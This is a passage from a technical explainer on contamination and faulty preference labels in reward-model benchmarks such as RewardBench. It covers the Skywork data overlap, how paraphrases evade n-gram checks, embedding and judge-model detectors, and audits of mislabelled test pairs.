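Preference 700K and Nectar are older collections that many developers had used for models on the leaderboard, so the problem extended beyond Skywork.

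In the first version of the Skywork data, each matched test prompt had at least eight matching training prompts on average. Either Llama repeated the same prompts many times or many of the matches are stock phrases, but the counts alone don't show which.

To clean the collection for version 0.2, Liu and colleagues removed matching pairs only from Magpie Ultra. This cut the number of matching training prompts by 92%, from 5,402 to 445, but the number of test prompts with a match fell by only about a third. The 92% drop therefore makes the data look cleaner than it was.

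### Scores after cleaning

Liu and colleagues retrained both of their reward models on the cleaned data:

| Model | Training data | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | v0.1 | 92.5% | 95.8% | 87.3% | 90.6% | 96.2% |
| | v0.2 | 93.1% | 94.7% | 88.4% | 92.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | v0.1 | 93.8% | 95.8% | 91.4% | 92.0% | 96.1% |
| | v0.2 | 94.3% | 96.1% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 98.1% |

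Both averages rose after cleaning, though they should have fallen if the overlap had inflated the original scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences different from those in RewardBench, although they saw no obvious difference when they inspected the prompts. The increases could instead be due to chance, since they were only about half a point and the paper reports one result for each model and dataset. The researchers also used a small validation set to decide when to stop retraining, which may have raised the scores a little.

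The Reasoning scores are the most informative, because 530 of the 673 matched test prompts are in that section. If the overlap had given the models a large advantage, cleaning the data should have lowered the Reasoning scores most, but they rose for both models. Liu and colleagues also removed every pair with a matching prompt, including those still in version 0.2, and got almost identical results. This is fairly good evidence that the overlap did little to raise these models' scores.

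It is much weaker evidence about leaks in general, because only the prompts matched. Llama wrote the responses in the Magpie Ultra pairs, and another reward model's scores determined which was chosen, so a model that memorised a prompt from them still had to judge RewardBench's responses. The retraining experiment doesn't test what happens when the test's responses and preference labels leak as well, which could have a far larger effect. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting leaks, cites earlier work showing that a model can memorise test items without using them to answer.

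Cleaning the preference data also can't undo what a model learned earlier. The smaller reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which belongs to the same family as the model that reproduced the prompts. If Meta trained both Llama models on the same material, the original and retrained reward models had the same early exposure to the prompts, and comparing them can't show the effect of that exposure.

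Even the collection without any matches may contain paraphrases of test prompts, which the program can't find.

### How a paraphrase escapes

The prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" has nine words, so it contains only three runs of seven consecutive words. All three include "that", so changing it to "which" breaks every run, and the edited prompt no longer matches the original. The reWordBench paraphrase, "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", shares no two consecutive words with the original.

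Requiring longer runs reduces false alarms but misses more copies. With runs of 13 words, even an exact copy of the ocean prompt would go unnoticed, because the prompt has fewer than 13 words.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model can gain from training data that passes such a check. A strong language model, such as GPT-4, reworded the test items, and a program compared each new version with the original. If the program found an overlap, the language model reworded the item again.

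One original problem says Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In the paraphrase, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day" and Janet "consumes three of them for her morning meal". The longest word sequences the two versions share, such as "muffins for her friends", have only four words, but both versions require the same calculation, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, which sell for $18.

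The researchers then trained models on the reworded tests and evaluated them on the originals. These are the results for the models with 13 billion parameters:

| Test | Before | After training on paraphrases | After training on the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.8% | 85.9% | 100% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 28.7% | 95.3% | 100% |
| HumanEval (code) | 36.0% | 81.1% | 100% |

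The trained model beat GPT-4 on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Training on translated questions still gave much of the advantage. After training on MMLU questions in Chinese, the same model scored 80.9% on the English originals.

These figures are close to a worst case. On MMLU, Yang and colleagues trained the models on the reworded test 16 times, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The models also answered questions directly rather than acting as reward models. The experiment shows that a model can learn most of a test from a training set that shares no long run of words with it, but it doesn't show how much ordinary leaks raise scores.

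### Looking for meaning instead of words

Embedding similarity can find some paraphrases, but Yang and colleagues found that no single similarity threshold worked for all subjects. Different questions in abstract algebra often look alike, so a threshold low enough to catch paraphrases in sociology would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

For each test item, their detector first uses embeddings to find the most similar training items. GPT-4 then checks whether each candidate and the test item are rewordings of each other. The embedding search can include loose matches because GPT-4 filters out the false ones, and GPT-4 has to check only a few candidates per test item, however large the training set is.

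To compare detection methods, the researchers used sets of 200 pairs from MMLU, half of them paraphrases and half random. The measure was again F1, which here combines the share of paraphrases found with the share of alarms that were correct:

| Method | English paraphrases | Chinese translations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of 10 words | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from a model for English | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
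| Embeddings, then GPT-4 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The ranges cover three subjects. The zeros in the first row are expected because the researchers had kept only paraphrases without such overlaps. Random pairs are easy to reject, so real training data, which contains many similar questions, would be harder for every method.

Applying the detector to real data, they found rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by an OpenAI model. As with Magpie Ultra, a language model produced material very close to a public test without anyone asking it to, but this time much of the wording was different. For example, HumanEval's problem of writing a function that "sums numbers from 1 to n" appears in CodeAlpaca as a summation of all numbers between 1 and n.

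### Current practice

Model developers' papers from 2026 show that cleaning methods still differ. *Tmax* (2026) describes training for models that work in a computer terminal and checks only for shared runs of 13 tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models and compares their data with 208 tests using runs of eight tokens. Its developers acknowledge that this method can't find paraphrased or translated items, so the low overlap they report, at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data, covers only copied wording.

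*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses a method much like Yang and colleagues' detector. A program compares test questions with the prompts in the training data, looking for shared runs of 8 and 13 words and measuring embedding similarity. If the similarity reaches 0.75, or at least half of a test question's runs appear in a training prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 decides whether there is a leak. Checking only the prompts makes sense for most tests, but it could miss a leaked pair of responses from a reward model test.

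Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developer Ai2 publishes, for passages that duplicate the meaning of benchmark problems. They searched all of the later training data and a 1% sample of the earlier data, and had Gemini judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces. None of the published cleaning methods they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

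A training problem can count as a duplicate under this definition even if it didn't come from the test. MBPP's exercises include flattening a nested list and sorting a dictionary by value, which many people could have written independently. The definition also covers training problems that are more general than the test problem. The 100% figure therefore reflects how ordinary the exercises are as much as how badly the test has leaked.

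The training experiments in the same paper suggest a more worrying problem. Even if developers could identify every leaked item and drop it from the test, scores on the remaining items might still be too high. Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, into two halves and mixed rewritten versions of one half into ordinary training data, making up 5% of the examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the *other* half than the same models trained without the rewrites.

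The size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers set the number of rewrites per test item to match their estimate for MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common, but they found no duplicates of MuSR items in the data they searched. On ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, training on rewritten puzzles gave almost no benefit.

### Is a paraphrased test a new test?

Paraphrasing the prompts in a leaked test may not be enough to make the test reliable again. If developers have trained on the original prompts, they have also trained on paraphrases of the new ones, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a model can apply what it learned from one wording to another.

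Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested this remedy directly. They took ten models that showed no sign of having seen five question-answering tests, then trained each model on each test to create a leak. They also rewrote the tests in up to 20 ways. For every type of rewrite, they calculated two shares of questions:

- **Fidelity** is the share on which the model without the leak gets the same result, right or wrong, for the original and the rewritten question.
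- **Resistance** is the share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after the leak.

The unchanged test has a fidelity of 100% by definition. An unrelated test could have high resistance, but its fidelity would be low because it measures something else. A useful rewrite needs both. These are average results after a mild leak, with one pass through the test mixed into other training data:

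| Rewrite | MMLU, fidelity | MMLU, resistance | RepliQA, fidelity | RepliQA, resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88.2% | 100% | 70.9% |
| Synonyms | 93.5% | 88.8% | 96.4% | 77.3% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 87.2% | 88.6% | 99.5% | 71.0% |
| Several rewrites combined | 68.6% | 90.1% | 95.7% | 87.1% |
| New questions about basic facts | 65.5% | 97.1% | not tested | not tested |

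RepliQA asks about invented people and places, so the models could not have learned the answers elsewhere. The leak changed the results on 29% of its questions, and on the same share after translation into Chinese and back. Substituting synonyms reduced the leak's effect somewhat on RepliQA but hardly at all on MMLU. None of the rewrites meant to keep the meaning was significantly more resistant to the leak than the original on all five tests.

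Heavier rewriting protects better against the leak but can change the question. One combined rewrite turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about elections in the United States, so the original answer was no longer right. Entirely new questions based on the old ones protected best, but a language model also had to supply their answers, and some were wrong.

Sun and colleagues didn't test reward models, for which paraphrasing the prompt may help even less. Rewording the prompt of a leaked preference pair leaves both responses unchanged, so the model may recognise them. Changing the prompt so that the preference label reverses is a better defence. A model that has memorised "Dolphin and shark" as the better response will get the desert prompt wrong unless it takes the prompt into account. Reversing the label takes more work than paraphrasing because the builders need to check the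 new label.

Researchers can also use paraphrases to detect leaks. Lambert's textbook describes tests that slightly change the questions to see which models have trained on the originals. But a lower score on the new version doesn't prove a leak. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording can raise or lower models' results, which memorisation alone can't explain. The losses of 7 to 16 points on reWordBench's paraphrases could likewise come from leaks, sensitivity to wording or both.

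Comparing similar models is more informative. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) examined 154 items from JudgeBench, a test for judge models, whose prompts ask for the letter of the final answer to be written five times in a row. Wang removed this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that shouldn't affect which response is correct. Four Skywork reward models lost 4.6 to 5.9 points. The fifth, the 2025 model that scored 96.0% on RM-Bench, fell from 80.5% to 66.9%. Because the change was the same for all five, the extra loss suggests that this model had learned something specific to the test's format. Wang calls the method imperfect and doesn't claim to have proved a leak. The extra loss amounts to only about 12 items, and Skywork AI had not released the training data that could settle the question.

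### Fresh and private prompts

A paraphrased test is therefore still useful for measuring stability, but paraphrasing doesn't reliably fix a test that has leaked. Prompts that no developer has seen are safer. Yang and colleagues recommend one-time exams, like the problems in a weekly programming contest. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used unreleased prompts from real users, and models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. The newer test also has harder questions and a lower score for random guessing, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of leaks.

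Fresh prompts are expensive. Sun and colleagues cite a cost of more than $120,000 for GPQA's 448 expert-written science questions, or about $270 per question. Prompts also stay fresh only until someone publishes them. RewardBench 2 has been public since June 2025, so new reward models may have trained on its prompts, its responses or rewrites of either.

Wang therefore argues that some reward model tests should keep their data private. This is easier for reward models than for many other systems because developers often release them for download, so the owner of a test can run them without sending the prompts to anyone. After the Skywork case, Lambert added a warning flag to the leaderboard for models known to have trained on the overlapping data. Wang sees a perverse incentive in current practice, because such a flag can penalise developers who publish their training data while those who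 keep it secret avoid scrutiny. Private test data would reduce that incentive.

The main drawback of a private test is that outsiders can't inspect its preference labels. Lambert traced the Skywork overlap because both the test and the training data were public, and outside researchers need the same access to find pairs in which the response labelled worse is actually better.

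## Checking that the preference label is still correct

When a builder rewrites a prompt or a response, the stored preference label still marks the response that was better before the rewrite. Someone has to check whether that response is still better.

### Four ways a label breaks

A paraphrase can drop a constraint. Suppose the prompt is "Suggest three vegetarian dishes I can cook in under 30 minutes", and the rejected response includes a bean stew that takes two hours. If the paraphrase is "What are three vegetarian dishes I could cook?", the stew is a good suggestion, and there is no longer a reason to reject the response.

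An altered prompt can stay so close to the original that a response written for it also answers the original. Land and Bikel found a case in LLMBar's Neighbor subset where a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface and how to prevent it. The rejected response was apparently written for a question about warping, a common cause of prints coming loose. It recommends glue stick, a hotter surface and other practical remedies, while the chosen response gives vague advice such as using a smooth surface.

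A rewritten response can gain or lose an error. If the rejected response says that the First World War ended in 1919 and the paraphrasing model writes 1918, both responses are now right. The chosen response gains an error if the model changes "from 1961 to 1963" to "for three years".

Finally, both responses can be equally good even when the rewriter made no mistake. Another LLMBar prompt asks for a slogan for an environmental organisation. The chosen response is "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time", and the rejected one, written for an altered prompt, is "Preserving Nature's Symphony: Harmonizing for Wildlife Conservation". Land and Bikel think the choice between them is only a matter of taste.

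### An invented audit

To see how the usual checks work together, suppose a builder has 500 rewritten pairs. In 300 of them, a language model has paraphrased the prompt and both responses. In the other 200, the rejected response answers an altered prompt. Forty of the 500 labels are wrong, but the builder doesn't know this.

The builder runs four automatic checks, has a person read every pair that a check flags, and removes the pairs with faulty labels. The counts are made up:

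| Check | Good at finding | Often misses | Pairs flagged | Faulty labels found | Faulty labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Paraphrases that change the subject | Negations and changed numbers | 20 | 2 | 38 |
| Entailment test | Dropped or added constraints | Faults in the responses | 35 | 13 | 25 |
| Three judge models | Clear reversals | Mistakes the judges share | 41 | 7 | 18 |
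| Programs | Wrong final answers, broken code | Anything they don't test | 4 | 3 | 15 |

The reader looks at 100 flagged pairs and removes 25. That leaves 475 pairs, of which 15 still have faulty labels.

### Similarity and entailment

Embedding similarity is cheap, but it mostly measures whether two texts have the same topic. Compare the ocean prompt, "Name two animal species that live in the ocean", with "Name two animal species that do not live in the ocean." The simplest possible vectors just count words. The first prompt has nine different words, the second has the same nine plus two more, and their cosine is

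$$\frac{9}{\sqrt{9}\times\sqrt{11}} \approx 0.90$$

The correct paraphrase "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea" shares four of its nine words with the original, so its cosine is 4/9, or 0.44. With a threshold of 0.7, the negation passes and the paraphrase fails. Trained embedding models represent "sea" and "ocean" as close in meaning, so they would score the paraphrase much higher. But the negated prompt still has the same topic and nearly the same words, so it usually passes with these models too.

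Some builders set an upper limit on similarity for altered prompts, which has the opposite problem. A strict limit could exclude the negated prompt, even though it would make an excellent altered prompt because no ocean animal is a correct answer to it.

An entailment test uses a model to judge whether one statement follows from another. Prompts are requests, so the builder first turns each one into a statement about the response, such as "The response names two animal species that live in the ocean." Two prompts are equivalent if each statement follows from the other. The negation fails in both directions, but a dropped constraint fails in only one, so the builder has to run the test both ways. For example, a response that names two ocean species must name some ocean species, but one that names some may not name two.

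For altered prompts, the original statement should *not* follow from the altered one. A response that names two large ocean species also names two ocean species, so the test would flag "large" as too small a change. It would probably miss the 3D printing pair, because explaining why prints warp doesn't logically imply explaining why they come loose, but that response does both. Someone has to compare the response with the original prompt to find such cases.

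Entailment models also make mistakes, as BERT did on sentence pairs changed by Kaushik and colleagues' editors. Newer language models are far better at recognising paraphrases, and GPT-4 did well in Yang and colleagues' leak detector. But the random pairs in that test are easier to judge than near misses such as negations, so its results probably overstate how well a model would do in an audit.

There is less evidence about how often people overlook a change. Researchers checked GPT-4.1's rewrites by hand, for example, but only to measure how well the model rewrites.

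### Judge models from different families

In the invented audit, three judge models from different developers compare the two responses to each prompt, in both orders and without seeing the label. They can declare a tie. The builder flags a pair if at least two judges disagree with its label.

Real judges share many of their mistakes. If three judges were each wrong on 10% of pairs and their mistakes were unrelated, at least two would be wrong on only 2.8% of pairs (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), but shared mistakes raise that figure. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared labels that GPT-4, Llama and people gave to 200 quotations. Llama's labels had an F1 score of 0.62 against GPT-4's but only 0.44 against the human majority's, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between two models from different families can therefore reflect tendencies that people don't have.

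A builder can reduce this problem by keeping the judges separate from the models that wrote the responses. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) does this in its test of how reward models score an agent's whole sequence of actions. Three judges score each sequence, and the median is used as its score. A second judging pass then directly compares the two sequences in each pair, and the builders keep only pairs on which both methods agree. Two people check a sample.

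Labels from judge models cause a further difficulty when the test is meant for judge models, because a judge with similar preferences to the labeller will score well. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) discusses this circularity. Its labels started as scores that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini gave to long research reports. Three annotators with doctorates then ranked the reports independently, discussed any differences and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. This human check is especially important because the test keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at most 10 points out of 100, so a small error by the judge can reverse the label.

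A strict agreement rule also costs good material, as when RewardBench 2's two-judge filter discarded about 30% of the Factuality items.

### Programs that verify answers

A program can count the dishes in a list, compare a final answer with a known solution or run code against tests. It gives the same result every time and isn't influenced by polished writing, but it can check only what its author thought of.

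Land and Bikel describe a coding pair in RewardBench where the tests behind the label evidently missed a bug. The task is to average the integers between two numbers and round to the nearest integer. The chosen code always rounds down, so for 1 and 2 it gives 1 instead of 2. The rejected code, supposedly the buggy version, rounds correctly.

The label can also depend on the testing environment. In one pair from JudgeBench, the rejected solution used a library that wasn't installed on the test system. The chosen solution ran there but used a slower method, which would probably have exceeded the time limit on the site the problem came from.

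### Blind relabelling

After the automatic checks, the builder draws 100 of the remaining 475 pairs at random and gives them to two people. They work separately, see the responses in random order and don't know the stored labels.

Hiding the stored label from annotators during an audit matters because people tend to accept a suggested answer, so an audit that shows the label will probably find too few errors. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, some annotators reviewed labels that a model had suggested, and the measured performance of models rose significantly when the resulting labels were used as ground truth.

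The answer options also matter. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) gives annotators separate options for a tie between two good responses and for two responses that both fail, cases that a forced choice would hide. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used a similar design for ordinary classification datasets. Five workers reviewed each suspicious item and chose the given label, the suggested correction, both or neither. The item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five supported the given label.

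Suppose the builder's two annotators give the same verdict on 93 of the 100 pairs. Some of that agreement is luck. If each of them picks the first response 48 times, the second 48 times and a tie 4 times, they would agree by chance on 0.48² + 0.48² + 0.04² = 46.2% of pairs. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.93 - 0.462}{1 - 0.462} \approx 0.87$$

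Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If we take chance agreement as 50%, LLMBar's 94% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.88.

Published kappas are not always comparable, because some builders calculate them after removing disagreements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for NVIDIA's large training set of human preferences. Three to five people compared each pair, but the researchers kept only the three verdicts closest to each other and dropped pairs on which even these three differed widely. The kappa therefore measures agreement in the cleaned data and is little guide to how often people disagreed at first.

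### From the sample to an error rate

The builder's annotators discuss their seven disagreements and settle on a verdict for every pair. Three of these verdicts differ from the stored labels. One is the reverse of the label, and the other two are ties.

Three faulty labels in 100 give an estimate of 3%, but the sample is small. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. At a true rate of 0.6%, a sample of 100 would contain three or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and at 8.5% it would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For the 475 pairs, this means somewhere between 3 and 40 faulty labels. (The interval is really slightly narrower, since the sample covers a fifth of the set.)

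Even a sample of 100 items with no errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to 3.6%. Calculating this limit requires an error count, which RMGAP, for example, doesn't report for the 20% of items that were inspected.

With only 475 pairs, it makes more sense to read them all than to audit a sample. At three minutes per pair, this would take each annotator about 24 hours.

### How label errors change accuracy

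Let *A* be a reward model's accuracy with perfect labels and *e* the share of labels that are reversed. The test counts the model as right if the model and the label are both right or both wrong:

$$\text{observed accuracy} = A(1-e) + (1-A)e = A - e(2A-1)$$

The standard model in reWordBench's training experiment was right on 93.6% of the original Chat items. If rewriting reversed 5% of the labels, its observed accuracy would fall by 4.4 points to 0.936 − 0.05 × 0.872 = 89.2%, even if its accuracy against correct labels stayed at 93.6%.

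The drop on paraphrased items was 5.0 points. A faulty-label rate of 5% among those paraphrases could explain most of the drop, but nobody has counted the faulty labels, so there is no evidence that the rate was that high.

The formula assumes that the original labels were all correct, that every faulty label is reversed, and that the errors are unrelated to which pairs the model finds difficult. The assumption about reversal is easy to relax. When two responses are equally good, the model matches the label half the time, so each tie lowers measured accuracy half as much as a reversal. With 1% reversals and 2% ties, as in the builder's sample, a model with a true accuracy of 93.6% would score about 1.7 points lower.

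The errors are probably related to difficulty. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which deliberately adds faulty labels to training data, treats random reversals and annotators' mistakes as different kinds of noise, because people's mistakes depend on the item. Suppose 5% of the labels are reversed. If they are all on hard pairs, where the model would be right half the time, its expected score doesn't change. If they are all on pairs it would certainly get right, its score drops by 5 points.

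Label errors also shrink the measured differences between models. With 5% of labels reversed at random, a 10-point gap in true accuracy becomes a 9-point gap, and a perfect model scores 95%.

A dataset good enough for training may be too noisy for testing, because wrong labels do much less visible damage in training. When *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reversed 10% of the labels in a reward model's training data, pair accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Reversing 10% of the test labels would lower a measured accuracy of 93.6% by 8.7 points. Training averages over many examples, whereas testing assumes that every label is correct.

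### What independent audits have found

Land and Bikel carried out the largest audit, with 114 models and 20,986 items from seven tests. They used item response theory, a method for analysing exams. The probability that a model agrees with an item's label is

$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

θ stands for the model's ability and *b* for the item's difficulty. The value *a* sets how quickly the probability changes with ability, while *c* and *d* are the probabilities for very weak and very strong models. They fitted each item twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. If *d* = 0 fits better, stronger models tend to reject the label, and the method flags the item.

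It flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 then weighed arguments from models on both sides and judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Because the unflagged group is much larger, that 3% would be about 550 items, compared with roughly 700 among the flagged. Land and Bikel also read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted a label where they saw a matter of taste.

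The share of flagged items varies widely:

| Test | Part | Items analysed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat | 196 | 13% |
| | Chat Hard | 412 | 10% |
| | Safety | 398 | 4% |
| | Reasoning | 1,120 | under 1% |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise Instruction Following | 112 | 21% |
| | Focus | 406 | 10% |
| | Factuality | 380 | 10% |
| RM-Bench | Chat, easy pairs | 292 | 15% |
| | Chat, hard pairs | 349 | 32% |
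| | Mathematics, hard pairs | 1,385 | 3% |

Precise Instruction Following has the highest rate in RewardBench 2, despite its thorough checks. The response that satisfies the added constraint is labeled as preferred, even when another response serves the user better.

The high rate for RM-Bench's hard chat pairs comes largely from rewriting. When GPT-4o summarised a correct response, it sometimes left out the answer. For example, one prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The chosen response is a single sentence restating the task, while the rejected one contains a working program. A reward model is right to prefer the program, but the test counts this preference as a bias towards style.

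On another 27 items, every general language model rejected the label, so the method had no variation to analyse. Land and Bikel checked these by hand and judged 22 to be mislabelled and 5 to be a matter of taste. All but three came from RM-Bench.

Some of the altered prompts for Focus were evidently too close to the originals. In one example, a user asks about the first case of religious worship in human history. The chosen response cites cave art, early graves and a temple from about 9600 BCE. A rejected response cites burials from around 100,000 years ago, which answers the question better.

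The estimate that at most 3% of Focus items have two equally good responses is based on Skywork-Reward-V2's score. It holds only if the model had no way to pick out the labelled response other than by its quality. In the audit, Land and Bikel found that this model agreed with 78% of the flagged labels across the preference tests, compared with 38% for other models. It may have trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it closely to these tests, and either would undermine the estimate.

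Ordinary preference data can have worse labels. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human preference dataset. They measured how a language model's confidence in each label changed when it saw a similar labelled pair as an example, and flagged the 450 most unusual pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that most contradicted it and confirmed 191 errors. It also judged 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs to be faulty.

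That rate depends heavily on the judge. When Song and colleagues added Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges, at least two of the three judges confirmed 118 of the 191 errors, and all three confirmed 38. If the same proportions held for the random pairs, the error rate would be about 11% when at least two judges had to agree and 4% when all three did. The judges differed mainly in their confidence threshold for calling a label wrong, so an error rate from a single judge is hard to interpret without knowing the instructions it was given.

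One human audit, by contrast, mostly confirmed the stored labels. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) had doctoral students specialising in language processing relabel 50 RewardBench items, drawn from those that its ten best models missed most often. Three people judged each item, and the majority agreed with the stored label in 98% of cases.

This is hard to reconcile with Land and Bikel's findings, because faulty labels should be especially common among the items that good models get wrong. The sample may have come mostly from Reasoning, which makes up almost half of RewardBench and has few flagged items, but the paper doesn't say how many items came from each category. One error in 50 is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%.

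### Did GPT-4 set some of RewardBench's labels?

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues argue that RewardBench is no longer relevant for the best reward models. One of their reasons is that GPT-4 determined the labels of some Chat Hard pairs, which would favour reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements.

The argument comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which compared its own best reward model with one from Skywork AI:

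| Part of Chat Hard | Pairs | HelpSteer2-Preference model | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | 95.0% | 96.0% | 1.0 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | 88.8% | 89.6% | 0.8 |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | 76.1% | 78.3% | 2.2 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | 87.0% | 97.8% | 10.8 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | 72.3% | 91.5% | 19.2 |
| MT-Bench | 37 | 75.7% | 86.5% | 10.8 |

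*HelpSteer2-Preference* attributes the labels in the last three rows to GPT-4. The gap is large on exactly those rows, and the Skywork model's training data included OffsetBias, which GPT-4 helped create.

For LLMBar, the criticism is inaccurate. GPT-4 helped to write the GPTInst and GPTOut pairs, but Zeng and colleagues decided which response was better. The gap could instead arise because the Skywork model was trained on similar pairs from OffsetBias, which copied GPTInst's method. Zeng and colleagues do acknowledge that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage as a judge on GPTOut because it wrote the worse responses.

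The criticism does apply to the 37 MT-Bench pairs. Lambert and colleagues chose pairs in which GPT-4 had rated the better response 7 or 8 out of 10 and the worse one 5 or 6. They describe all of RewardBench's responses as human-verified, but Land and Bikel's audit suggests that this check missed some errors. The audit flagged 17.8% of the MT-Bench pairs, compared with 4.0% to 6.7% in the various parts of LLMBar. In one flagged pair, a user asks about business etiquette in Japan. The chosen response lists 13 points, including that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the rejected response is shorter and accurate.
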